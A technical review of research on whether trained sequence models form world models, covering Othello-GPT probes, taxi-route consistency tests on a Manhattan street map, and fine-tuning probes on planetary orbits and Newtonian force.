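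The argument against a world model is that the network's rules are tied to particular squares and leave out conditions that matter. Someone who understood Othello would not need a separate rule for A4, and would never assume that B4 and C4 had changed colour without checking whose discs were on them. On this view, the network has learned what usually happens after each move but has no general rule for how moves change the board.

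The opposing case starts from the network's architecture, which has too few layers to update the board one move at a time. If the sixth layer completes the board for move 20, only the seventh and eighth layers can use that board when the network processes move 21. The network therefore has to work on many moves and squares in parallel. Commenters on the post by Lin and colleagues argue that any parallel computation looks like a collection of local checks when examined closely. One compares it to a circuit that adds two numbers, in which each component performs a trivial logical operation and none looks like an algorithm for addition.

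The comparison is fair, but an adding circuit gives the right answer for every pair of numbers. The rule for A4 is sometimes wrong, and the network depends on other rules to correct it. The important question is whether the rules together are right on every legal board or only on the common ones.

Some results support the view that the rules compute one shared board. When Singh and colleagues removed the probe's directions for a square and trained a new probe, accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which they treat as chance. This suggests that the network keeps no second linear copy. Baldwin replaced the entire vector for the latest move with one he calculated from the board of a different game. When he did this in the middle layers, the network still clearly separated legal from illegal moves on the new board. The later layers can evidently work from a board without the history that produced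 it.

The network's mistakes would provide more direct evidence. Cao and colleagues had Othello-GPT generate 1,000 games by sampling from its own predictions, and 115 of them contained an illegal move. If the probe shows a wrong board just before those moves, and several rules misfired on the wrong squares, the local rules explain the failure. A correct board would suggest instead that the error came from how later layers use the board, or from the sampling, which occasionally picks an improbable move. Lin and colleagues suggest that rare cases their rules handle badly might explain the network's errors, but they leave the check to later work.

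It would also help to know how similar the rules for different squares are. If they were shifted and rotated copies of a few templates, they would amount to a compact algorithm repeated across the board, whereas unrelated rules would look more like memorised regularities. Lin and colleagues also propose training networks of different sizes, because a smaller one might lack room for so many special cases and have to learn something more general. One commenter suggested trying a narrower network.

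Lin and colleagues studied the network trained on random games, as did Singh and colleagues. That network did well when Vafa and colleagues tested whether it treats different move sequences that lead to the same board alike, so a network can use local rules and still do well on those tests. The version trained on championship games did badly on them, so comparing the two networks' rules would be a better test of whether the rules cause the failures.

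## 2024: the Manhattan taxi model fails tests over whole routes

Vafa and colleagues designed the tests that separated the two Othello networks. The tests apply to any world with a finite number of states, but the team tried them mainly on taxi routes. They started from the proof that predicting next moves exactly amounts to recovering the whole world.

In the proof, a model accepts a move if it gives the move a probability above zero, and accepts a sequence if it accepts every move in it. A sequence is legal if and only if each move is legal after the moves before it. So a model that accepts exactly the legal moves after every legal sequence also accepts exactly the legal sequences.

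The proof requires an exact match, which the random column-picker in tall Connect-4 doesn't achieve. The state there is just the number of disks in each column, so a board with n rows has (n + 1)⁷ states, of which n⁷ have no full column. With 1,000 rows, (1000/1001)⁷ of the states, or 99.3%, have no full column, and every column is a legal move in those states.

The column-picker does so well because very different boards can allow the same moves for a long time. Suppose board A has 500 disks in every column, and board B has 501 in the first, 499 in the second and 500 in each of the others. Every sequence of fewer than 500 moves is legal on both. The shortest sequence that separates them is 500 disks dropped into the first column, which fit on A but not on B.

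The Myhill-Nerode theorem, a 1950s result about formal languages, guarantees that a separating sequence always exists. Two sequences are equivalent if every continuation is either legal after both or illegal after both. A finite automaton can describe the legal sequences if and only if they fall into a finite number of groups of equivalent sequences, and the smallest such automaton has one state for each group. Any two of its states therefore differ in at least one continuation, but a test of single moves will miss the difference if it only appears in longer continuations.

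### Comparing pairs of sequences

Let L(q) be the set of continuations that are legal from state q, and M(s) the set that the model accepts after sequence s. The boundary between states q₁ and q₂, written B(q₁, q₂), contains the continuations that are legal from q₁ but illegal from q₂ only because of their last move. On the four-corner street, the boundary between corners 2 and 3 contains E E, E W E E, W E E E and some longer continuations. The model's boundary between two sequences, Bₘ(s₁, s₂), is defined the same way, with M in place of L.

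Vafa and colleagues compare the two boundaries with two scores, in which the backslash means "but not in":

recall = |B(q₁, q₂) ∩ (M(s₁) \ M(s₂))| / |B(q₁, q₂)|

precision = |Bₘ(s₁, s₂) ∩ (L(q₁) \ L(q₂))| / |Bₘ(s₁, s₂)|

Recall is the share of the real differences between two states that the model detects. Precision is the share of the model's differences that are real. For example, the route E ends at corner 2 and the route E E ends at corner 3. A model that places the taxi at corner 2 after both routes accepts the same continuations after both, so its recall is 0. A model that places it at corner 2 after the first route and corner 4 after the second rejects every continuation it should reject after the second, so its recall is 1. But it also rejects another E after the second route, which is legal at corner 3, so its precision is 0.

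The distinction test measures both precision and recall on sequences that lead to different states. The compression test uses two sequences that lead to the same state, so there are no real differences between them and recall is undefined. Precision is 1 if the model's boundary is empty and 0 otherwise.

Neither test is enough alone. The random column-picker treats all boards alike, so it would pass every compression test but have a recall of 0. A model with a consistent but wrong map could also pass the compression test.

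Trained networks give every token at least a tiny probability, so in practice the researchers count a token as accepted if its probability is above 0.01. For the taxi models, the compression test has four steps:

1. They pick a state at random, which means a current intersection and a destination.
2. They walk backwards through the street map at random to build two different routes of equal length that end at that intersection. The routes are short enough to leave time to reach the destination within 100 moves.
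3. The model generates 30 complete continuations after the first route, using only tokens it accepts.
4. They score the same continuations after the second route. If the model rejects one token in one continuation, the pair fails.

The distinction test computes the real boundary from all continuations of five moves, estimates the model's boundary from 30 samples, and averages the results over 1,000 pairs of states. It draws both states at random from the whole city, so few pairs will involve neighbouring corners with the same legal turns, and most should be easy to tell apart.

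### Three ways to learn a city

The map came from real street data and had 4,580 intersections. The possible moves were eight compass directions, and the median intersection had two legal moves. For two of the three training sets, the researchers took pickup and drop-off points from New York taxi rides in early 2014 and computed routes between them. For the third, they instead generated random walks and listed the place where each walk ended as its destination.

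| Training set | Route | Sequences | Tokens | Model analysed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | Shortest route by distance | 2.9 million | 120 million | 89.3 million parameters |
| Noisy shortest paths | Shortest route after adding random traffic to every street | 31 million | 1.7 billion | 1.5 billion parameters |
| Random walks | Random start, length and turns | 91 million | 4.7 billion | 1.5 billion parameters |

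They trained both sizes of model on each set and analysed the one that predicted held-out routes better. On new pairs of origins and destinations from the test set, the models produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time. The shortest-path model found the shortest route in 97% of cases.

The new tests gave a different picture:

| Model | Legal next move | State probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
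|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| True map | 1.00 | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The probe on the shortest-path model identified the taxi's intersection 91% of the time, but the model passed the compression test, which checks whether it treats equivalent routes alike, on only 10% of route pairs. The random-walk model distinguished different states almost perfectly but failed the compression test on half of the pairs.

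The difference between the two larger models probably comes from the variety of their routes rather than the amount of training. The noisy-path model processed about 8.4 billion tokens in five passes through its data, while the random-walk model processed about 4.7 billion in one pass. A random walk visits streets and combinations of turns that no sensible driver would choose.

Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) found in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* that the random-walk model's performance had not converged after one pass over the training data, so they trained on the same walks for six passes. A standard transformer then scored 0.65 on compression. They also trained a version with an added objective, in which a small extra network predicts the transformer's next final-layer vector from its current one and the next token. This pushes the transformer to store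 everything relevant about the route so far in a single vector, and it raised the score to 0.71. At least some of the earlier model's shortfall was therefore due to how it was trained, although neither change brought the score close to 1.

### Forcing the taxi off its route

Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the poor scores mattered for driving. In the detour test, the model chooses a route as usual, but at each move there is a fixed chance that the researchers replace its choice with another legal turn. The replacement is either random or, in the adversarial version, the legal turn that the model considers least likely. A route to the destination of acceptable length always remains. The table gives the share of valid routes for each chance of a detour:

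| Model and type of detour | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths, random | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths, adversarial | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths, random | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Noisy shortest paths, adversarial | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random walks, random | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
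| Random walks, adversarial | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

The 1% column is the strongest evidence against the shortest-path model. Its training routes average about 38 moves, so a 1% chance of a detour at each move would produce at least one detour in about 32% of rides. With random detours, 31% of rides failed, so a single detour was apparently enough to make most routes fail.

After a detour, the taxi is still at an ordinary intersection with an ordinary destination, which the model could probably reach if it started a new ride from there. The detour would have little effect on a model that based its moves only on the current state. The shortest-path model evidently depends on the route so far, which after a wrong turn is unlike anything in its training data.

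The random-walk model's failures are harder to explain, since it had seen many pointless turns and its performance barely fell until half the moves were detours. When Beckmann and colleagues repeated the 75% adversarial test on 10,000 pairs of origins and destinations, 63.6% of rides stopped at the destination, 25.6% ended in an illegal move and 10.7% stopped in the wrong place. The forced turns had kept the taxi far from its destination late in the ride, so the test combines unfamiliar turns with an unusual stage of the journey. Positions at least 40 moves into a ride with at least 20 still to go made up 32.3% of those in the test, compared with 0.4% in ordinary held-out rides.

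The compression score was also a poor guide to performance under detours. Teoh and colleagues also trained a model to predict several future tokens jointly. Its compression score was only 0.32, about half that of their standard transformer, but with random detours at 75% of moves, 87% of its routes were valid, compared with 85% for the standard model.

### Drawing the map from the routes

The most memorable result was a picture. Vafa and colleagues had the random-walk model generate routes for 6,400 random pairs of origins and destinations, and looked for a street map that would make those routes possible. Their algorithm starts with the real intersections in their real places but no streets, and follows each route move by move:

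1. If the map already has a street leaving the current intersection in the stated direction, the algorithm follows it.
2. If not, and the intersection already has the maximum number of streets (four in the main version), it abandons the route.
3. If there is room and a real street runs in that direction, it adds that street.
4. If no real street does, it invents one. It tries every intersection within half a mile as the endpoint and chooses the one from which it can follow the rest of the route for longest.

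The algorithm returns only real streets when it is run on valid routes. On the model's routes, it returned many streets that don't exist, including some labelled northwest that head east and others that would need flyovers. It also had to abandon 1,987 of the 6,400 routes.

About 20% of the model's routes were invalid, so the researchers checked whether a few random errors could produce an equally tangled map. They took valid routes, chose 20% of them, and changed the direction of one random move in each. The map drawn from these routes looked much more like Manhattan than the model's map did.

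This control rules out isolated errors scattered evenly over the city, but not a model that has the right map and loses track of the taxi's position. Suppose the taxi on the four-corner street is at corner 4, but the model places it at corner 2 and continues E E W. The first E is illegal, so the algorithm has to add an eastbound street from corner 4. The remaining moves, E W, can only be followed from corners 1, 2 and 3, so this "eastbound" street must lead west. A model with a perfect map would therefore have produced an impossible street. The control doesn't test for this kind of error, because its taxi continues from the correct place after each altered move.

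In 2026, Beckmann and colleagues used the model's activations to argue that this is largely what happened. The picture alone can't show whether they are right, because the algorithm always attributes the error to the map.

The map also shows where errors occurred better than how often, because a single invalid route can permanently add a street that doesn't exist. Vafa and colleagues drew further maps from 50,000 routes between pairs like those in the training data, where more than 95% of routes were valid, and found them incoherent too. But even at a 4% error rate, 50,000 routes would include 2,000 invalid ones, more than the roughly 1,280 used in the original map.

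Vafa and colleagues presented the work in 2024 at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. The map comes from networks trained only on turns in one city, though MIT's *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024) introduced the work to the public as a finding about generative AI in general.

### Othello games and seating puzzles

The researchers also applied the tests to the two original Othello-GPT networks, where training data again made the difference:

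| Trained on | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid games with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

As with the two networks' legal-move rates, this comparison can't separate the effect of the amount of training data from that of its variety. The test positions also favoured the synthetic network, because they came from random games, which resemble its training games far more than championship play. Vafa and colleagues simulated 1,000 of these games to find boards that more than one sequence reaches. Still, the championship network's score of 0.00 is worse than unfamiliar positions alone would suggest, given that its top move is legal about 95% of the time in ordinary games.

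A third experiment tested eight language models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3, on puzzles about three people in three seats. The state is the set of seating arrangements that fit the statements so far, and a new statement is legal if at least one of those arrangements also fits it. The researchers had no access to token probabilities for this experiment, so they asked each model whether a further statement was possible. A model failed on a pair of equivalent prompts if it gave different answers for any of five statements.

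GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but scored 0.21 on compression and 0.56 on distinction recall. In the paper's table, the highest compression score is 0.53, for the largest Qwen 1.5 model, although the text says that no model exceeded 40%. These scores are now mainly of historical interest, and they are a looser measure than the taxi scores. If a model judged each statement correctly 84% of the time and its errors were independent, its two answers would agree on all five statements in about 21% of pairs, which matches GPT-4's compression score. Ordinary reasoning mistakes could therefore explain that score.

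### How strict is the compression test?

The random-walk model's score of 0.50 sounds as if it mistakes the state half the time. But a pair passes only if all 30 continuations do. If each continuation fails independently with probability p, the chance of passing is

(1 − p)³⁰

which is about 0.5 when p is 2.3%. Each continuation is itself a long series of predictions. With 60 moves in each, a pair involves 1,800 predictions, and one rejected token in about 2,600 would be enough to produce a score of 0.50.

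Real failures are unlikely to be independent, and for the shortest-path model they clearly weren't. Its compression score was 0.14 with 10 continuations per pair, 0.12 with 20 and 0.10 with 30. If the failures had been independent, the score would have dropped to 0.14³, or about 0.003, with 30. The model must have failed some pairs on many continuations and passed others consistently, so strict scoring alone doesn't explain its low score. Vafa and colleagues don't report scores by number of continuations for the random-walk model, for which the calculation matters more.

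A model can score well on this test, since the synthetic Othello network scored 0.98 with the same number of continuations and threshold. The test has to look more than one move ahead to find the random-walk model's inconsistencies, because that model scored 100% on compression when the researchers looked only one move ahead.

The threshold has a large effect as well. A token with a probability of 1.1% after one route and 0.9% after the other fails the pair, even though the two predictions are nearly the same. These are the random-walk model's scores at other thresholds, from a smaller set of samples:

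| Threshold | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

Vafa and colleagues correctly conclude that the model is incoherent at every threshold, because no row is perfect. But scores of 0.79, 1.00 and 0.97 fit poorly with their description of the model as very far from the real map. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* calls the threshold ad hoc, which seems fair because the main score can range from 0.16 to 0.99.

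It is also unclear what a failed pair shows. Beckmann and colleagues reran the original code on the random-walk model and got 0.524. They then varied the test, taking 60 pairs of 12-move routes, with both routes in each pair ending at the same intersection, and changing only the destination.

| Moves to destination | Median continuation | Illegal moves per 1,000 | Compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 17 moves | 0.06 | 0.983 |
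| 5–11 | 43 moves | 0.10 | 1.000 |
| 12–20 | 62 moves | 0.11 | 0.933 |
| 21–30 | 72 moves | 0.27 | 0.817 |
| 31–45 | 83 moves | 1.18 | 0.700 |
| 46–60 | 86 moves | 4.45 | 0.400 |
| 61–99 | 85 moves | 9.18 | 0.167 |

If the model failed only because it didn't recognise that two routes end at the same corner, its score should not depend so heavily on the destination. Longer continuations give the model more chances to fail, but across the last three rows the length hardly changes and the score still falls from 0.700 to 0.167, as the model makes illegal moves more often along the way. Many failed pairs therefore seem to reflect mistakes made later in the ride, after a start that the model handled correctly. These failures still show that the model doesn't follow the map reliably, but they are weak evidence that it had merged or split states at the point where the two routes met.

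### Legal moves that nobody makes

Under this definition of recovery, a model trained on purposeful behaviour can also fail because it predicts that behaviour correctly. On the four-corner street, the only shortest path from corner 1 to corner 4 is E E E. A model that perfectly predicts shortest paths between these corners gives W zero probability at corner 2, although W is legal there, so by the definition it has failed to recover the street. A model of strong chess players has the same problem with legal moves that give away the queen. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* notes that next-token training on good games does not let a model distinguish illegal moves from bad ones, since those games contain hardly any of either.

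This lowers distinction recall the most, because the metric requires the model to accept every legal continuation in the boundary. The low recall of both shortest-path models (0.20 and 0.24) and of the championship Othello network (0.27) is therefore hard to interpret. Precision can also fall if a model rejects a legal continuation from one intersection only because it leads away from the destination.

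If the shortest-path model assigned a small probability to pointless turns and a much smaller one to illegal turns, lowering the threshold to a value between the two would sharply raise recall. Recall never exceeded 0.29 at the four thresholds tested, so the model's probabilities apparently don't separate the two kinds of turn. But training did little to make the outputs reflect this difference, so the activations could still encode it.

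Compression is a fairer test, because a turn that is pointless after one route is equally pointless after another route with the same destination that ends at the same intersection. For random walks, the test is completely fair in principle, because the best possible prediction depends only on the current intersection, the destination and the number of moves so far. The test keeps all three equal, so an ideal predictor would score 1.00.

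Human games lack this guarantee. Karvonen's chess work showed that earlier moves carry information about the players' strength, so an ideal predictor can expect different moves on identical boards. Estimates of player strength may explain some of the championship network's compression failures, but they can't explain its illegal moves after detours.

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* proposes a less demanding standard. It cites E. Mark Gold's 1967 result that learning the exact set of legal sequences from examples alone is impossible in general, even for finite automata. Kleinberg and Mullainathan, who also co-wrote the taxi paper, showed in 2024 that learning to produce only legal sequences is possible under reasonable assumptions. The achievable goal is therefore soundness, meaning that the model's chosen move is legal after every legal sequence. This standard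 needs no probability threshold. A sound model can ignore bad moves when choosing its own, but it still has to handle bad moves by others, and stronger adversaries exploited this in chess in 2026.

But a model can satisfy soundness with very little knowledge of the world. On the four-corner street, the taxi is at corner 1 or 3 after an even number of moves and at corner 2 or 4 after an odd number. A model that always answers E in the first case and W in the second never makes an illegal move, and it only has to track whether the number of moves is odd or even.

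## 2025: fine-tuning tests of what a model has learned

Giving a network a second task that depends on the state can reveal whether it relies on a shortcut like the odd-and-even rule. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) did this in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* by fine-tuning, which means training an already trained network further on a small dataset for a new task.

Many rules fit any small dataset, and a learner's inductive bias is the kind of rule it tends to learn. Vafa and colleagues argue that a network with a world model should tend to learn rules that depend only on the state. Their test, which they call an inductive bias probe, is behavioural despite its name, and it changes the network, unlike the probes described so far.

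### Random labels on a line of five cells

The simplest world in the study is a line of two to five cells. A sequence starts at cell 1, and each move is left (L), right (R) or stay. In an article for the public, MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa compares it to a frog on a row of lily pads that calls out each move. With five cells, L is illegal at cell 1, R is illegal at cell 5, and every other move is legal. The test has five steps:

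1. The researchers give each cell a random label, 0 or 1, and label 100 sequences according to the cell where each one ends.
2. They fine-tune a copy of the trained network to predict these labels.
3. They record the copy's predictions for other sequences.
4. They repeat this with new random labels until they have 100 fine-tuned copies.
5. For many pairs of sequences, they count how often a copy predicts the same label for both.

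The sequences R and R R L both end at cell 2, so every copy should give them the same label. R R R ends at cell 4, which has its own random label, so its predicted label should match R's in only about half the copies.

Let m(x) be a copy's prediction for sequence x, and φ(x) the state that x leads to. The two measures are

R-IB = P(m(x) = m(x′)) when φ(x) = φ(x′)

D-IB = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′)) when φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)

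where P is the share of agreements over all copies and pairs. R-IB measures whether the network respects the state, and D-IB whether it distinguishes between states. Vafa and colleagues then rescale both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. The first three rows below show what three idealised learners would score on the five-cell line, and the last shows the scores of the trained transformer.

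| Learner | R-IB | D-IB, two inner cells | D-IB, other pairs of cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracks the cell | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Merges the three inner cells | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Guesses at random | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Trained transformer | 0.48 | 0.63 | 0.71 |

If the rescaling is linear, an R-IB of 0.48 means that two predictions for the same cell agree about 74% of the time. A high D-IB means little without a high R-IB, because random guessing also produces a perfect D-IB.

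### Five kinds of network

Vafa and colleagues tested five designs on the line and on Othello: the transformer, two older recurrent networks (RNN and LSTM), and two newer designs (Mamba and Mamba-2). All but the transformer carry a summary forward from one item in the sequence to the next. As a baseline, they fine-tuned untrained networks on the same labels. In each cell of the table, the first score is for the untrained network and the second is for the trained one.

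| Network | Line, R-IB | Line, D-IB | Othello, R-IB | Othello, D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.35 → 0.57 | 0.75 → 0.80 | 0.23 → 0.63 | 0.99 → 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.46 → 0.78 | 0.72 → 0.92 | 0.44 → 0.56 | 0.68 → 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.27 → 0.48 | 0.74 → 0.68 | 0.71 → 0.70 | 0.84 → 0.62 |
| Mamba | 0.26 → 0.57 | 0.77 → 0.87 | 0.30 → 0.68 | 0.93 → 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.24 → 0.62 | 0.79 → 0.86 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.90 → 0.69 |

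On the line, every network's predictions were more consistent with the state after training, but no score came close to 1. Scores were high for two cells and fell as the line grew longer, and the transformer scored lowest throughout.

The contrast is less meaningful on the five-cell line than in Othello. On the line, all five networks' top predictions were legal 100% of the time, but staying put is legal everywhere, so a program that always answers "stay" would score the same. In Othello, no single answer is always legal, and the trained networks' top moves were legal between 99.2% and 99.9% of the time.

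The Othello scores cover only the first ten moves of a game. The researchers tested the network on 210 openings made of the same ten moves in different orders, so that it couldn't succeed just by recognising which squares players had used. The scores also depend on how many labelled examples the network receives. With 10, the transformer scored 0.86 on R-IB and 0.36 on D-IB, and with 500 it scored 0.58 and 0.85. With few labels it apparently gave most boards the same answer, while more labels led it to treat even identical boards differently. A learner that worked from the board would have scored 1 on R-IB with any number of labels, so the lower scores still show that the fine-tuned transformer didn't work from the board.

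The untrained transformer did as well as the trained one or better on these two measures, but that doesn't show that training on Othello left the model without a useful representation of the board. When the researchers fine-tuned both on larger tasks that depend on the board, the trained one did much better. It judged which colour had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, against 75.4% for the untrained one, and which half of the board held more black discs with 96.5%, against 85.5%.

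Vafa and colleagues report that networks with better scores on the probe also transfer better to such tasks. They combine the two measures into R-IB / (1 − D-IB) and give its correlation with accuracy on three tasks as 0.48, 0.65 and 0.96, leaving out the sign. Recalculating the correlations from the paper's scores gives nearly the same sizes across all ten networks, trained and untrained, but the sign is negative, so networks with a higher ratio tended to be less accurate. The untrained RNN has a large effect on this result, because its nearly random predictions give it a ratio of about 23 while no other network reaches 5. But the correlation is also negative among the five trained networks. The published numbers therefore don't support the claim that doing well on the probe predicts useful transfer.

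### Grouping states by their legal moves

If the networks don't extrapolate from the state, they might extrapolate from something coarser. Because the networks are trained to predict the next move, Vafa and colleagues suspected that they group states with the same legal next moves. On the five-cell line, this would produce three groups: cell 1, cells 2 to 4, and cell 5.

They tested this by splitting D-IB into one part for pairs of different states with the same legal moves and another for pairs with different legal moves.

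| Network | Line, same moves | Line, different moves | Othello, same moves | Othello, different moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RNN | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| LSTM | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| Transformer | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| Mamba | 0.76 | 0.93 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

Every network was worse at distinguishing states with the same legal moves. In another experiment, when networks fine-tuned to predict the entire Othello board got it wrong, the predicted board often still allowed exactly the same moves as the real one.

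This is good evidence that the networks tend to merge states with the same legal moves, but a network that fully merged them would score 0 in the "same moves" columns. Merging also can't explain the low R-IB scores, because a network that merged cells 2, 3 and 4 would still treat two routes to cell 2 alike. On the line, cells with the same legal moves are also closer together on average than other pairs. A network that encoded the frog's position as a number and tended to give nearby positions similar labels could therefore produce some of the same gap without grouping cells by their legal moves.

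A network that merged cells 2 and 4 completely would also be unable to predict when R becomes illegal, because the two cells, like corners 2 and 3 of the taxi's street, differ only in what is legal more than one move ahead. A transformer might still blur the difference in its final layers, which produce the next prediction, as long as its earlier layers keep that information available for later moves.

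Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found something similar in a transformer trained on random Othello games. In any position, only some squares affect which moves are legal next. Linear probes were more accurate on those squares than on the others, and the gap grew in deeper layers.

They attribute this to how training changes the network. An error in predicting the next move directly adjusts the activations at the current position, which favours the squares that matter now. Errors in later predictions also affect these activations, because later positions draw on the current one through attention. The network uses the same parameters at every position, so anything it learns for one position carries over to the rest.

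Rofin and colleagues retrained the network from the same starting point and measured how far each of these signals moved it towards its final representation of a square. For squares that didn't affect the next move, the direct signal's effect was indistinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval −4.7 to 2.7). The effects of the other two signals were above zero, with intervals of 0.6 to 3.1 for later predictions and 2.9 to 9.9 for shared parameters. They conclude that the network also learns these squares, but less robustly. In September 2026, Beckmann and colleagues reported that such grouping can coexist with a detailed map in the taxi model as well.

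### Predicting orbits without recovering gravity

For the result that drew the most replies, Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with one to ten planets and a star between half and five times as heavy as the Sun. They recorded the positions at intervals of a week or six months, and divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins with one token per bin. They then trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on the resulting 20 billion tokens.

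The model predicted orbits with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means the predictions explain all of the variation. Its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller 100 steps ahead, than that of a baseline that assumed the planet hadn't moved.

In Newtonian mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. A planet with mass m₁ at distance r from a star with mass m₂ feels a force of

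F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where G is a constant. The researchers ran a version of the inductive bias probe with labels that were linear functions of the state. The fine-tuned networks often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones.

They then fine-tuned the network to predict the force itself. For the eight planets of our solar system, they supplied the correct force at 1% of the recorded points, and the network predicted it poorly at the others. In a larger experiment, they fine-tuned it on 9,000 systems with one planet each and tested it on 1,000 more, also supplying two correct forces for each test system. To find the law behind the predictions, they used symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits well without being too long. They ran it on five samples of predictions, which they call galaxies.

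| Sample | Recovered law: F is proportional to |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1 / sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1 / (1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48 / m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

None of these resembles Newton's law. A simple nearest-neighbour method given the true masses, positions and velocities recovered the correct law from all five samples, so the task was possible for a learner with direct access to the state.

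Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it builds a different law for each sample, but the formulas more likely differ because the network's predictions follow no simple formula. According to their appendix, they fine-tuned the network once and fitted each formula to a different random selection of its predictions. If no simple formula fits those predictions, the search will return a different bad fit each time. The second law is nearly constant, because the simulated planets have at most a thousandth of the Sun's mass, and with m₁ in solar masses the formula always gives about 0.54. The five laws show that the force predictions were bad, not that the network contains five theories of gravity.

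### Kepler's ellipses and Newton's forces

A network can predict orbits without computing forces. With enough past positions, it could fit an ellipse to them and continue along it. Johannes Kepler described orbits as ellipses with the Sun at one focus in the early 17th century, decades before Isaac Newton explained why they have that shape. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) asked whether changes in training would steer a transformer towards fitting ellipses or towards computing forces.

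Liu and colleagues began with the network that Vafa and colleagues had released. Each of its 7,000 bins per coordinate starts training as an unrelated random vector, so the network has no initial information about which bins are neighbours. After training, the best linear fit for a bin's position from its vector had an R² of only about 0.86, and points on a circular orbit turned into four blurred clouds. Liu and colleagues call this a deal breaker for recovering gravity. That seems too strong for a network that predicts positions so precisely, because later layers could compute distances that can't be read linearly from the input vectors. Liu and colleagues also allow that the map may be stored nonlinearly.

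They made three changes in their own networks:

- They supplied coordinates as continuous numbers, so that nearby points looked similar from the start.
- They added random noise to the past positions during training. Without it, small errors built up when the network continued an orbit by itself, and the planet often fell into the sun or flew away.
- They varied how many past positions the network could see.

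The last change made the difference between Kepler and Newton. For a short time step Δt, Newton's laws give approximately

x(t + Δt) ≈ 2x(t) − x(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where x is the position and a is the acceleration, which depends on the force. Two positions are enough to predict the next one, if the network can work out a. Two positions are a poor basis for fitting an ellipse to noisy data.

When the network could see only 2 positions, linear probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999 and the shape and orientation of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.9. When it could see 100 positions, the R² was about 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the ellipse. The network that saw 100 positions predicted orbits more accurately, so learning Newton's method was no advantage for the task. The researchers got the network to learn that method by withholding useful information.

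Each network encodes the other's quantities fairly well, so the two differ in precision. The equation above also makes part of the Newtonian result less surprising. Rearranged, it gives the acceleration as a sum of three positions with fixed weights, so a linear probe can recover the pull's direction and strength along each axis from any layer that encodes all three positions precisely enough. The total size of the force is a better test, because a weighted sum of positions doesn't give it.

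Liu and colleagues also used an easier world, with one planet per system, one time interval and the same gravitational strength everywhere, so their network never had to infer a star's mass from its planet's motion, whereas the original network did. They looked for the force with probes and did not repeat the inductive bias test. Their results therefore explain why a network might not learn forces, but don't show whether the test would have detected them.

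The original test requires the analyst to specify a world model in advance, which Vafa and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. This is harmless for Othello, because the random labels depend only on whether two boards are the same. For planets, however, the labels were linear functions of Newton's variables. Once the star's mass is known, the shape of an orbit and the planet's place on it determine the planet's position and velocity. A network that represented orbits in Kepler's terms could therefore hold the complete state in a form that makes those labels hard to learn, and it would then do badly because its variables differed from Newton's.

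### Failing to use what is there

Fine-tuning may also miss or destroy a network's encoding of the force. In *The Observer Effect in World Models*, Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) repeated the orbit experiment with a transformer of the same size. They compared a fully fine-tuned copy with a linear probe on the unchanged original network. They tested both on predicting the force in 50 sets of systems unlike those in the training data.

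| Method | Correlation with true force | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on the raw coordinates | 0.45 | 65.2% |
| Linear probe on the unchanged network | 0.91 | 24.5% |
| Fine-tuning of the last layer only | 0.65 | 45.3% |
| Fine-tuning of the whole network | 0.05 | 81.5% |

The trained network evidently held much more information about the force than the fine-tuned copy used. Internò and colleagues also found a likely cause. The original training data covered stars of many different masses, but every star in the fine-tuning data had the same mass. During fine-tuning, the activations in the deeper layers changed almost completely. Individual neurons also tracked speed and distance less closely, but the correlation fell by only about 0.15, which probably doesn't explain the whole collapse.

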